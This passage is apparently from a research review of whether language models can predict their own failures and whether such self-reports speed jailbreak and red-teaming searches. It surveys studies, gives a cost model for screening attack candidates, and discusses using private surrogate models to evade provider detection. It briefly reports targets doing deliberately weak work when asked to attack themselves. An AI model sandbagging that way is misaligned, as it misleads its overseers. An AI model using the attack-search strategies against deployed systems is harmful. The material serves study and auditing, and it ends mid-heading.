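| How often will a given feature appear in your answers? | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| What exactly will your answer be? | +0.33 | +0.39 |
| Can you write an edit that would alter your answer? | +0.54 | +0.63 |

No fixed reply could serve as a baseline guess on the last two tasks, so their skill is just the raw score. These two tasks account for nearly all of the positive skill. Larger models probably benefit in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 18 models on the benchmark's main leaderboard, had an average skill of only +0.147 across all nine tasks, and general ability did not determine the ranking. Some smaller models had more skill than several frontier models at predicting whether a change would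 alter their answers.

A model with negative skill on the tasks that ask for a probability may still rank prompts usefully. The simple predictor uses the overall rate at which the model's answers change, which the model itself does not have. Suppose a model estimates a 90 percent chance of a change for every prompt where its answer does change, and 60 percent for every other prompt. If changes are rare, its estimates are far too high and its skill is well below zero, but it still ranks every prompt where its answer changes above all the others. Skill reflects both sensitivity and bias, whereas d′ measures sensitivity separately.

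### How frontier models get it wrong

In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a man's weight in a math problem works out to 498 pounds, but an added note gives his recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the note and do the arithmetic. But in ten trials each, GPT-5.5 followed the note nine times and Gemini all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was right, since it followed the note in only three of ten trials.

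Opus 4.7 was wrong about its own behavior on other tasks. One word problem included an instruction to report a smaller number than the true one. The model said this instruction affected its answer most, but it had ignored the instruction in all five trials. Its answer depended instead on the request to give the time in hours, because without that request it usually answered in minutes.

A safety example showed the same pattern. Opus 4.7 predicted that a warning to assume bad intent was the change most likely to make it refuse a certain question, but the warning made no difference in five trials. The only change that caused a refusal was a requirement to format the answer as a list of short sentences, and it did so in one trial of five.

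In each case, the model predicts what a sensible reader of the prompt would expect. It seems to work out how a careful assistant should behave rather than how it tends to behave itself. This seriously limits its use for finding jailbreaks, because red-teamers most need help finding surprising failures, which common sense is least likely to reveal. However, these examples are hand-picked failures, so they illustrate such errors but aren't evidence of how common they are.

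### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng and colleagues made their training questions from about 100 other datasets. A second model proposed changes to a prompt, the target model answered with and without each change, and the outcome became the correct answer to a question about the target. They trained three open-weight models with reinforcement learning, rewarding better answers. Average skill across the nine tasks rose from −0.007 to +0.092 for Llama 3.1 8B, from +0.080 to +0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from +0.108 to +0.120 for Qwen3-8B.

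Some of the improvement carried over to tasks left out of training. When the models trained only to estimate how likely a change was to alter their answers, Llama's average skill rose to +0.061, while GPT-OSS and Qwen gained about as much as they had from training on everything, or more. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct examples, did not carry over and left Llama worse on average than before, often because Llama produced gibberish on unfamiliar tasks.

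Part of the gain came from better formatting. Replies in the wrong format get the worst possible score on the benchmark, and training made them rarer. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-reports accounted for 88 percent of Qwen's improvement, but only 45 percent of Llama's and 38 percent of GPT-OSS's.

The results also look weaker without the two tasks that have no simple predictor. Across the other seven, average skill before training was −0.10 for Llama, −0.03 for GPT-OSS and −0.01 for Qwen. After training, it was almost exactly zero for all three, meaning that on average they did about as well as a predictor that gives the same reply every time. The clearest exception was choosing which of three changes would most affect an answer, where all three models ended with positive skill.

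Training can also change the behavior that a model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior and found that the models partly learned to describe their behavior before the training. Zeng and colleagues tested for this problem by updating the correct answers during training. This brought no improvement, so the effect was probably small in their setup. The gains they did get from training do not clearly reflect introspection, because a model trained on another model's behavior could sometimes predict that model better than it could predict itself.

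### Finding the edge of a decision

To turn a refusal into an answer, an attacker needs to know in which direction to change a request, and how far. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, studied a harmless version of this problem. Seven models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an American of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the three datasets had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and map exactly where a model's answer changed. They then asked each model to alter an input so that its own answer would flip.

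The models nearly always managed this, but with far larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but it overshot the boundary on the three datasets by an average of 16, 42 and 50 percent of the full range of inputs. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often set the floor area and every room count to the maximum. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 2.89 percent of the time.

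When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models found it 14.9 percent of the time, but most of their other edits were too small to change it. On the income questions, asking for the smallest edit reduced the share of edits that worked from 97 to 36 percent.

The researchers ruled out an unstable decision boundary and an inability to measure edits as explanations. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 percent of the edits that failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question, so the boundary was stable. The stronger models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. The models seemed not to be trying to predict their own behavior. In 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, none considered how the model itself would respond to the edited input, and the decision was treated as some other system's. Telling the model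 to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

These models are old, and newer ones may be better at this. But the datasets had at most four features, and requests to a chatbot can vary in far more ways.

### Weaknesses that models reveal without stating

Much newer models have similar trouble describing their weaknesses, although some of the information missing from their descriptions can be found elsewhere. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) studied 27 open-weight and 6 proprietary models that take images as well as text, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before answering any test questions, each model saw two examples of a kind of visual task, such as counting objects or reading text, and predicted how many of 100 similar questions it would get right.

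The open-weight models predicted an average score of 84 percent but scored 72 percent, while Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its score by 18 points. More importantly for ranking, the models' predictions barely distinguished the tasks that were hard for them from the easier ones. Given a pair of tasks, the open-weight models' predictions identified the harder one only 52 percent of the time, whereas other models' average scores would have identified it 94 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall score almost exactly, but the task for which it predicted its lowest score was one of its best.

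Kim and Moon then had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and recorded the probability it assigned to its own answers. To test whether this probability could identify weaknesses peculiar to the model, they removed the part of each model's results that other models' average accuracy could explain, and correlated the probability with the remainder. For the open-weight models the correlation was +0.26, compared with +0.12 for their stated predictions. The difference was larger for the two proprietary models whose answer probabilities are available. GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities had a correlation of +0.46 and its stated predictions −0.03. For Terra the figures were +0.16 and −0.45.

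Asking a model for its confidence right after each answer didn't close the gap, as the correlation was only +0.13. Three models trained to predict their own accuracy became much better at estimating their overall accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but they still picked the harder of two such tasks only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

The models' processing therefore contains information about their weaknesses that does not appear in their self-reports. A developer can read this information without a self-report, and so can an outsider if the company discloses output probabilities. Kim and Moon measured visual accuracy, though, so the same signal may not show where a model's safety training is weak.

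### Consequences for an attack search

The evidence best supports using a model's self-predictions to rank requests. A well-calibrated model can sort plain requests into those it will refuse and those it will answer, but an attacker or auditor could sort most of them without help. A useful ranking would have to order requests that look about equally likely to fail. The nearest evidence for this is Gondil's d′ of 0.5 to 2.1 near the boundary and the small positive skill that trained models showed at picking the most influential of three changes. If this ability carried over to disguised requests, testing them in ranked order would be better than testing them in random order, at least for some models.

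The models in the self-modeling benchmark were hardly better than the simple predictor at naming the part of a prompt that most affected their behavior, and Opus 4.7's mistakes were plausible enough to mislead someone who didn't check them. An auditor can check a diagnosis fairly easily by removing the part the model named and seeing whether its behavior changes, so even an unreliable diagnosis can be useful as one hypothesis among several.

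Generation looks strongest in the table, where the three models could write an edit that changed their own answer more than half the time. But the score does not penalize large edits, and Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can easily change its answer by rewriting almost all of the input. A jailbreak has to keep the harmful purpose of the request and change only the response. If an edit makes a dangerous question harmless, the target will answer it, but the attacker gains nothing.

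## Does a model know more about itself than another model can learn?

If another model can predict the target as well as the target predicts itself, limiting access to the target's self-reports protects very little, because an attacker can use the other model instead. The developer has a reason to restrict access to them if the target has privileged access, meaning that it can predict its own behavior better than another model can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting language models, cites evidence both for and against privileged access.

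### Comparing a model with an outsider

To show privileged access, it is not enough for a model to predict itself better than it predicts some other model, because the other model may simply be harder to predict. A fair test holds the target fixed and changes the predictor. Researchers train the target and a second model on the same records of the target's behavior, then ask both about new cases:

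own-model advantage = target's accuracy about itself − outsider's accuracy about the target.

The two models then swap roles. If each predicts its own behavior better than the other does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

The standard version of this test comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked models to predict simple properties of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character of the next word or whether a number would be odd or even. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see how each model answered.

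Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy rose to 49.4 percent on datasets that were not in its training. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same examples, predicted GPT-4o's behavior correctly only 36.6 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

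In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had been trained to predict its own behavior on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed the model's behavior, but the new training included no questions about the model itself. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behavior.

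Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their answers by simulating themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, for instance when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also make the result less useful to an attacker, who could learn the same thing by sending the prompt. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would answer their questions.

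The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to jailbreaking, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5 percent accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5 percent accurate.

### Similar models predict each other

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out another explanation for an own-model advantage, which is that every model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Llama's guess about what a language model would write comes from the same training as Llama's own writing, so the guess will tend to match Llama's writing better than GPT-4o's, even if Llama has no access to its internal states. To rule this out, the outside model that predicts the target has to be as similar to the target as possible.

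They tested 21 open-weight models without any fine-tuning. Some were near twins, trained in the same way from different random starting values. In one experiment, they measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways: by the probabilities it assigned to the sentences, and by asking it which was better. For every pair of models A and B, they then correlated A's answers with B's probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis was

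correlation = *a* + *b* · similarity(A, B) + *c* · same,

where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models can introspect, *c* should be positive.

More similar models predicted each other better, but after accounting for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, about which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The correlations in the grammar experiment were also low, never above 0.25 even when A and B were the same model.

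This does not refute Binder and colleagues, whose untrained models also did badly. Privileged access might appear only after training, and Song, Mahowald and Hu accept that larger closed models might show it. But Binder and colleagues never compared a target model with a nearly identical one, so similarity could explain some or all of their 17-point gap for Llama. Their second experiment does not rule this out, because a model whose behavior has changed is still more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

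### Conflicting results after training

The strongest evidence for privileged access since then comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint naming one of the options, then trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama. Qwen's score before training was 8.9 percent.

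*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on everyday behavior instead of planted hints and found no advantage. An automated investigator looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two variables. The models had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior.

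Qwen and Llama were each trained on 23,944 examples about themselves, and separately on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. The trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8 but did not beat it, although Opus had no training on either target and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. An attacker with a strong general model might therefore not need the target's self-report or a large record of its behavior.

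Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be fragile, or the greater variety of edits may mean that models need more data to learn the target's general habits before any advantage appears. Self-simulation could also explain the difference. When the hint is removed, Qwen's new answer is a single letter, which Qwen can work out itself. Everyday prompts usually lead to long responses, which Binder and colleagues' models could not predict.

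Zeng and colleagues got different results for different pairs of models. They trained models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt was to alter the target's answer. Qwen3-8B could predict Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama could predict itself. But when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, each model was better at predicting itself:

| Target | Skill of the target | Skill of the other model |
|---|---|---|
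| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.125 | 0.085 |

Zeng and colleagues caution that Llama was much worse at self-modeling before training, so its loss to Qwen may reflect weak general ability and does not rule out some privileged access. An attacker would use whichever model predicted better, regardless of the reason.

For broader habits, such as giving in to pushback or misusing tools, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behavior barely better than other models' behavior. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of +0.27 with their own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself. The frontier models in the study were better at predicting AI assistants in general but had no clear additional advantage in predicting themselves.

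Another model has therefore often done as well as the target at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the target's response, which is the prediction that matters most in a jailbreak search. Li and colleagues' hint task is the clearest exception.

### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments test more directly whether a model can report its internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it read a request about a word such as "dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Finally, he added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

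A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and named the concept before the concept had appeared in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general push toward "yes" does not explain the result.

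However, the ability was unreliable. In one trial, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

A follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found that open-weight models also detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms. Noticing an injection and naming it depended on largely separate processes, and the circuit for noticing was absent from models that had only learned to continue text. Suppressing the models' tendency to refuse or adding a trained adjustment to their activations made them detect injections much more often, so ordinary questioning may understate the ability.

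*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses the objection that models may only be noticing that something is abnormal, and argues that this still counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. It also cites evidence that detecting an injection and resisting its influence are separate abilities.

Detecting an injected concept is very different from forecasting a failure, because the concept is already active when the model answers, whereas a forecast concerns a response the model has not yet produced. An injection is also an artificial disturbance, and a successful jailbreak might not cause anything the model would detect as unusual. Even a correct report of "dust" doesn't predict how the concept will affect the model's behavior.

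Karvonen and colleagues' results show how large that last gap can be. They gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a target's activations, and none improved its predictions of how edits would change the target's behavior. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but seldom connected them. For the edits that mattered, one tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behavior only 0.6 percent of the time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a further obstacle to predicting a model's general habits. How often a model does something across many situations depends on all its weights, and may not be represented in its activations on any single occasion.

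### What an attacker could learn from a surrogate

A surrogate is a similar model that an attacker studies in place of the target. If how well a model predicts the target's failures depends only on its similarity to the target and its general ability, a similar and capable enough surrogate could predict them as well as the target can. The attacker could question the surrogate privately, so the target's safety would depend less on limits on what it reports about itself than on how similar a model the attacker could obtain.

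How well other models' behavior predicts a target's depends on the behavior being tested. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average measured behavior of other models had a correlation of +0.89 with the target's on a test of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but −0.09 on one test of whether agents follow policies. The target's own predictions were hardly better on that policy test, with a correlation of +0.11.

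If privileged access is real, the target can report things that an unrelated model can't work out, but a closely related model may share most of that access. Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. Some descriptions covered individual features, which are patterns that respond to one kind of text, such as city names. Others covered Llama's whole activation at one point in a text. Both kinds of description were scored out of 100.

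| Model giving the description | Individual features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target's predecessor and its instruction-tuned version did about as well as the target, while the larger Llama model and Qwen were far behind on whole activations. The larger Llama reached its scores only after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the target's. Without that conversion, it scored 63.9 and 12.6.

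This matters for products that companies build by fine-tuning an open-weight model. An attacker could train the public version to explain itself, and its explanations might apply to the product too. The evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues tested descriptions of activations rather than predictions of jailbreaks. The models also received the target's activations as input, which a customer with black-box access could not supply.

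A closed model may have no public relative similar enough to stand in for it. If privileged access is real, this is when the model's self-reports would be most valuable to an attacker. However, the experiments that found an advantage in predicting behavior all trained the target first. Such training does not always require access to the weights, since Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

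## How much could accurate self-prediction speed up a search for failures?

A red-teamer with accurate predictions of a target's behavior, from the target or a similar model, can test the most promising inputs and skip the rest. A simple calculation, made for this reference and not taken from published work, illustrates how much testing this could avoid. It covers only the ranking of inputs.

### Screening candidates before testing them

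Suppose an attacker or auditor has a large supply of candidate inputs, each of which makes the target fail with probability *p*. Without predictions, they must test an average of 1/*p* candidates on the target to find each failure.

Now a predictor screens every candidate, and the search attempts only those that the predictor flags. It flags a share *h* of the candidates that would succeed and a share *f* of those that would not. The chance that a candidate would succeed and also gets a flag is *hp*, so the number of candidates to screen per success is

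1 / (*hp*).

The search attempts every flagged candidate, including the false alarms, so the number of attempts per success is

[*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] / (*hp*).

If a prediction costs *r* times as much as an attempt, the total cost per success, measured in attempts, is

[*r* + *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] / (*hp*).

Screening pays when this total is below 1/*p*. Multiplying both sides by *hp* and rearranging gives

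*r* < (1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*).

The right-hand side is always less than 1, so screening never saves compute when a prediction takes as much compute as an attempt, even if the predictions are perfect.

The table shows this calculation for *p* = 1 percent and an unbiased predictor, meaning one whose miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. A d′ of 2.5 is close to what Gondil measured for GPT-5.2 on plain requests overall, and 0.5 is the bottom of the range near the refusal boundary.

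| | No screening | d′ = 0.5 | d′ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes flagged (*h*) | – | 0.599 | 0.894 |
| Non-successes flagged (*f*) | – | 0.401 | 0.106 |
| Candidates screened per success | – | 167 | 112 |
| Attempts per success | 100 | 67 | 13 |
| Total cost if *r* = 0.1 | 100 | 84 | 24 |
| Total cost if *r* = 1 | 100 | 234 | 125 |
| Screening pays if *r* is below | – | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Even the accurate predictor is wrong about 92 percent of the candidates it flags, because successes are so rare, but it still cuts the number of attempts by a factor of almost 8. If successes were rarer, this factor would approach *h*/*f* but never exceed it. That ratio is about 8.5 for the accurate predictor and 1.5 for the weak one, so the weak one can save at most a third of the attempts.

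A predictor that gives graded confidence allows a stricter cutoff. At a d′ of 2.5, a cutoff that catches half of the successes flags only 0.6 percent of the other candidates. The search then needs about 2 attempts per success, but it has to screen 200 candidates. If *r* is 0.1, the total work is equivalent to 22 attempts, slightly less than the 24 for the unbiased cutoff. If *r* is 0.01, it is equivalent to about 4 attempts, compared with 14 for the unbiased cutoff. An accurate predictor is therefore much more useful at the lower *r*. At a d′ of 0.5, a cutoff that catches half of the successes still requires 62 attempts per success.

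So far the candidates have been free. In many automated searches, an attacker model reasons at length before it writes each one, and screening throws some of the good ones away. If writing a candidate costs *k* attempts, screening pays only when

*r* < (1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*) − *k*(1 − *h*).

With the weak predictor, screening then loses money even if predictions are free, once a candidate costs more than about half an attempt.

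The model also assumes that the search recognizes a success when it gets one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that, on coding problems, trying more solutions does not lower a checker's rate of false positives, which limits what extra attempts can achieve. Screening might help. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, and a judge recognizes every real success but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses. Without screening, about a third of the apparent successes are real. After screening by the accurate predictor, about four fifths are real, as long as the predictor and the judge don't make the same mistakes.

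### What a prediction costs the developer, the customer and the holder of open weights

The value of *r* depends on who is searching and what limits them. A prediction may cost less money than an attempt but be just as visible to the provider.

A developer gains most from accurate self-prediction when tests are long. In an extreme case from engineering, *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had optimization programs and AI agents design aircraft wings. A detailed simulation of one wing took about 30 processor-core hours, while a learned model could estimate the result in about a second. If an AI agent takes hours over a task, a one-line prediction of whether it will misbehave could likewise take far less computation than running the task. But developers usually want to find many different failures, and a search that relied on the unbiased predictors in the table would miss 11 or 40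 percent of them.

The developer can also use a different model to predict the target's failures. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), which is about choosing the inputs on which to evaluate a model, uses a smaller surrogate model to make predictions with less compute, and counts that compute separately from the compute used to run the target. Self-prediction requires running the target, so it has to be more accurate than a small surrogate's prediction to justify the extra compute.

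For a customer with black-box access, each self-prediction is another query. It may cost less than an attempt because a yes or no is shorter than a full answer, but it may be just as conspicuous, because asking a model whether it would answer a harmful request means showing it the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models from its experiments partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. If the provider treats self-predictions and attempts alike, *r* is 1 in terms of exposure, and screening with the accurate predictor raises the number of visible queries per success from 100 to 125. A private surrogate of the same accuracy would lower it to 13. Customers who fear detection would therefore benefit more from a good surrogate than from the target's own predictions.

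Someone with a model's open weights can run both predictions and attack attempts in private, and can make predictions from the model's internal activations without asking it anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written a word. For 83 percent of requests in a mixture of malicious and harmless ones, the probes confidently predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse, and more than 90 percent of those predictions were right. Fewer than a thousand training examples were often enough, although the probes did worse on prompts that led to longer outputs. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found that using an internal refusal signal as a fast predictor cut an attack search's time per round by up to 72 percent on open-weight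 models, with competitive success rates. A written self-report takes longer to produce than a probe's prediction, so it would have to be more informative to justify the extra time.

### Unequal candidates and searches that learn

In the cost model, *p* is the same for every candidate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model shows a given behavior when it gets the same query repeatedly. Many queries that seemed harmless in a single test had a small chance of producing the behavior, and much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

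Ranking candidates can help more when success is spread unevenly among them. Suppose the average success rate is 1 percent. If every candidate works once in a hundred tries, no predictor can do better than chance. If one candidate in a hundred always works and the rest never do, a perfect predictor would find the working one with a single attempt. Jones and colleagues' findings suggest that success in real pools is often concentrated enough for ranking to help. But they also found that total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

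A related use of prediction is to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write the queries for a fixed budget. In one test, forecasts chose the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. The queries in this test did not adapt to the target's responses, whereas an attacker's would.

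A search that learns from its failures does not need 1/*p* attempts in the first place. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how this works for failures that waste computing resources, such as extremely long or repetitive outputs. They score each response by severity, keep the inputs that produced the most severe ones, and look for worse cases among variations on those inputs. The probability of the final event is then a product of larger probabilities:

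P(final event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(final event | last step).

If one input in ten passes each of four steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Independent sampling would need 10,000 trials on average to find one case, while a stepwise search only has to find a one-in-ten event at each step. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to bring out severe behavior and estimate its probability.

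Self-prediction saves less when the search already learns from feedback in this way. If feedback has raised *p* from 1 to 5 percent, a search without screening needs 20 attempts per success. At *r* = 0.1, the accurate predictor lowers the total to the equivalent of 5 to 6 attempts, which saves about 15 attempts, compared with 76 when *p* is 1 percent. However, a flat refusal doesn't give the search a natural score at every step, as output length does, so self-reports may still help against the most robust targets.

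Candidates in a real search are also related to each other. An attacker model often writes twenty variations on one idea, and they may all fail for the same reason. A predictor that is wrong about the idea will be wrong about all twenty, so its errors come in groups, and one group could use up a small query budget.

### How selection weakens a predictor

The values of *h* and *f* come from testing a predictor on a set of inputs, but a search soon tries inputs unlike those. Gondil's models predicted their responses to plain requests, while a jailbreak search produces disguised ones. The search also picks candidates that the predictor rates highly, and those ratings can be wrong.

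*WingBench* gives an example of this problem. Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers to predict when a simulation would fail to return a result. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random failing case above a random non-failing one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifiers were fairly weak even on data like their training data, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 if scores for both groups follow normal curves of equal width. On the designs that the optimizers proposed, the AUC ranged from 0.41, which is worse than chance, to 0.75, depending on the task and the classifier.

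Choosing the top-rated candidate causes a similar error even when the inputs stay the same. A candidate can come first because it is good or because its rating happens to be too high, and the more candidates there are, the more room there is for a lucky one. This is known as the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size when a search keeps the best-scoring of *K* candidates:

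overstatement = (1 − ρ) · σ · κ.

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, ρ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100. The formula assumes the scores come from fresh data. If ρ is one half, on average half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is due to luck.

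For an attack search, the practical effect is a higher false-alarm rate. If *f* doubles from 0.106 to 0.211 while *h* stays the same, a search using the accurate predictor in the table needs about 24 attempts per success instead of 13.

The unreliable safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had done well in ordinary tests. On attacked outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The paper attributes this to the unusual outputs that attacks produce. The choice of responses to label probably also contributed, because people labeled only those that another automated judge had flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the responses that a similar judge had misclassified. Self-predictions would have the same problem in a search that had already discarded the easy cases.

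When a developer fixes failures that a model predicted, *h* falls, because the remaining failures are disproportionately ones the model did not predict. If the developer fixes every failure the model predicted, *h* is zero for the rest.

### Refusing to predict and predicting falsely

A target may refuse to predict whether it would answer a harmful request. If it refuses half of these questions at random and the search drops those candidates, the accurate predictor still needs 13 attempts per success, but the number of candidates screened doubles to 224. At *r* = 0.1, the total effort rises from 24 to 35. The target would probably refuse most often on the most harmful requests, the ones an attacker cares about.

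The target might also make false predictions, for instance because its training discourages it from helping with attacks. If its flags are unrelated to its behavior, *h* equals *f* and every prediction is wasted. If it consistently reversed the truth, an attacker could find failures by testing the candidates it did not flag.

An attacker who suspects false predictions can check them against the target's behavior, but this takes many attempts when successes are rare. At *p* = 1 percent, collecting 20 successes takes about 2,000 unscreened attempts, and 20 is still a small sample for estimating *h*. A developer can make that many attempts more easily than a customer who is trying not to attract attention.

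### Diagnosis and generation

Ranking chooses among existing candidates, while diagnosis and generation can produce better ones, which raises *p*. The cost model does not describe how that happens, but it does show how much it would help. If a diagnosis raised *p* from 1 to 8 percent, the search would need about 13 attempts per success without any screening, the same number as with the accurate predictor.

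A target model's diagnosis of why an attempt failed can help a lot because the result alone contains so little information. When an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, its outcome carries only 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 20 features of a request caused a refusal. Testing them one at a time takes 10.5 tests on average. If the target names the right feature half the time and the auditor tests the named feature first, the average drops to 6, a reduction of over 40 percent.

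Research on improving prompts for ordinary tasks supports this. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model read records of a system's work, including written feedback such as error messages, diagnosed what had gone wrong and rewrote the system's instructions. On six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents, this scored 6 percent higher on average than reinforcement learning from numerical scores, with up to 35 times fewer trials. The written feedback may not explain the whole gain, since GEPA rewrites instructions while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. An outside model could also make the diagnosis, because it came from reading a record of the work.

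In *WingBench*, changing the candidates helped far more than reordering them. At the middle of three operating conditions, 26 percent of simulations returned a valid result when the optimizer used no feedback. Using feedback to reorder a fixed list of designs raised this to only 27 percent, while using it to guide new designs raised it to 77 percent. The fixed list had only 64 designs for 32 tests, so reordering could not have helped much. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of new candidates, which leaves more room for ranking to help, but the candidates would still be variations on the same ideas.

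Self-reports could guide the search for new candidates in the same way. In the small red-teaming study by Zeng and colleagues, the auditor read the target's account of its own vulnerabilities before planning an attack, which helped only a little.

A target could go beyond predicting its failures and write the candidate attacks itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own descriptions of themselves, proposes training a model to write inputs that make it break a stated rule. If this worked, the search would need few candidates from other sources, but a model that had found one reliable failure might keep producing versions of it. The target may also be unwilling to help. When Kang and colleagues had targets diagnose failed attacks on themselves, attack success rose from 57.3 to 63.2 percent. When the targets also had to write the next attempt,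 success fell to 46.2 percent because of refusals and what looked like deliberately weak work.

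## Have models' reports about themselves helped red-teamers in experiments?

Few experiments have given an attacker the target's own account of its weaknesses and measured the result. Kang and colleagues had the target diagnose failed attacks, and its diagnoses raised attack success by about six points. In their red-teaming study, Zeng and colleagues asked for a forecast of how the target would fail before the attack began, which is harder than explaining an attack that has already failed.

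### Forecasts for an auditor

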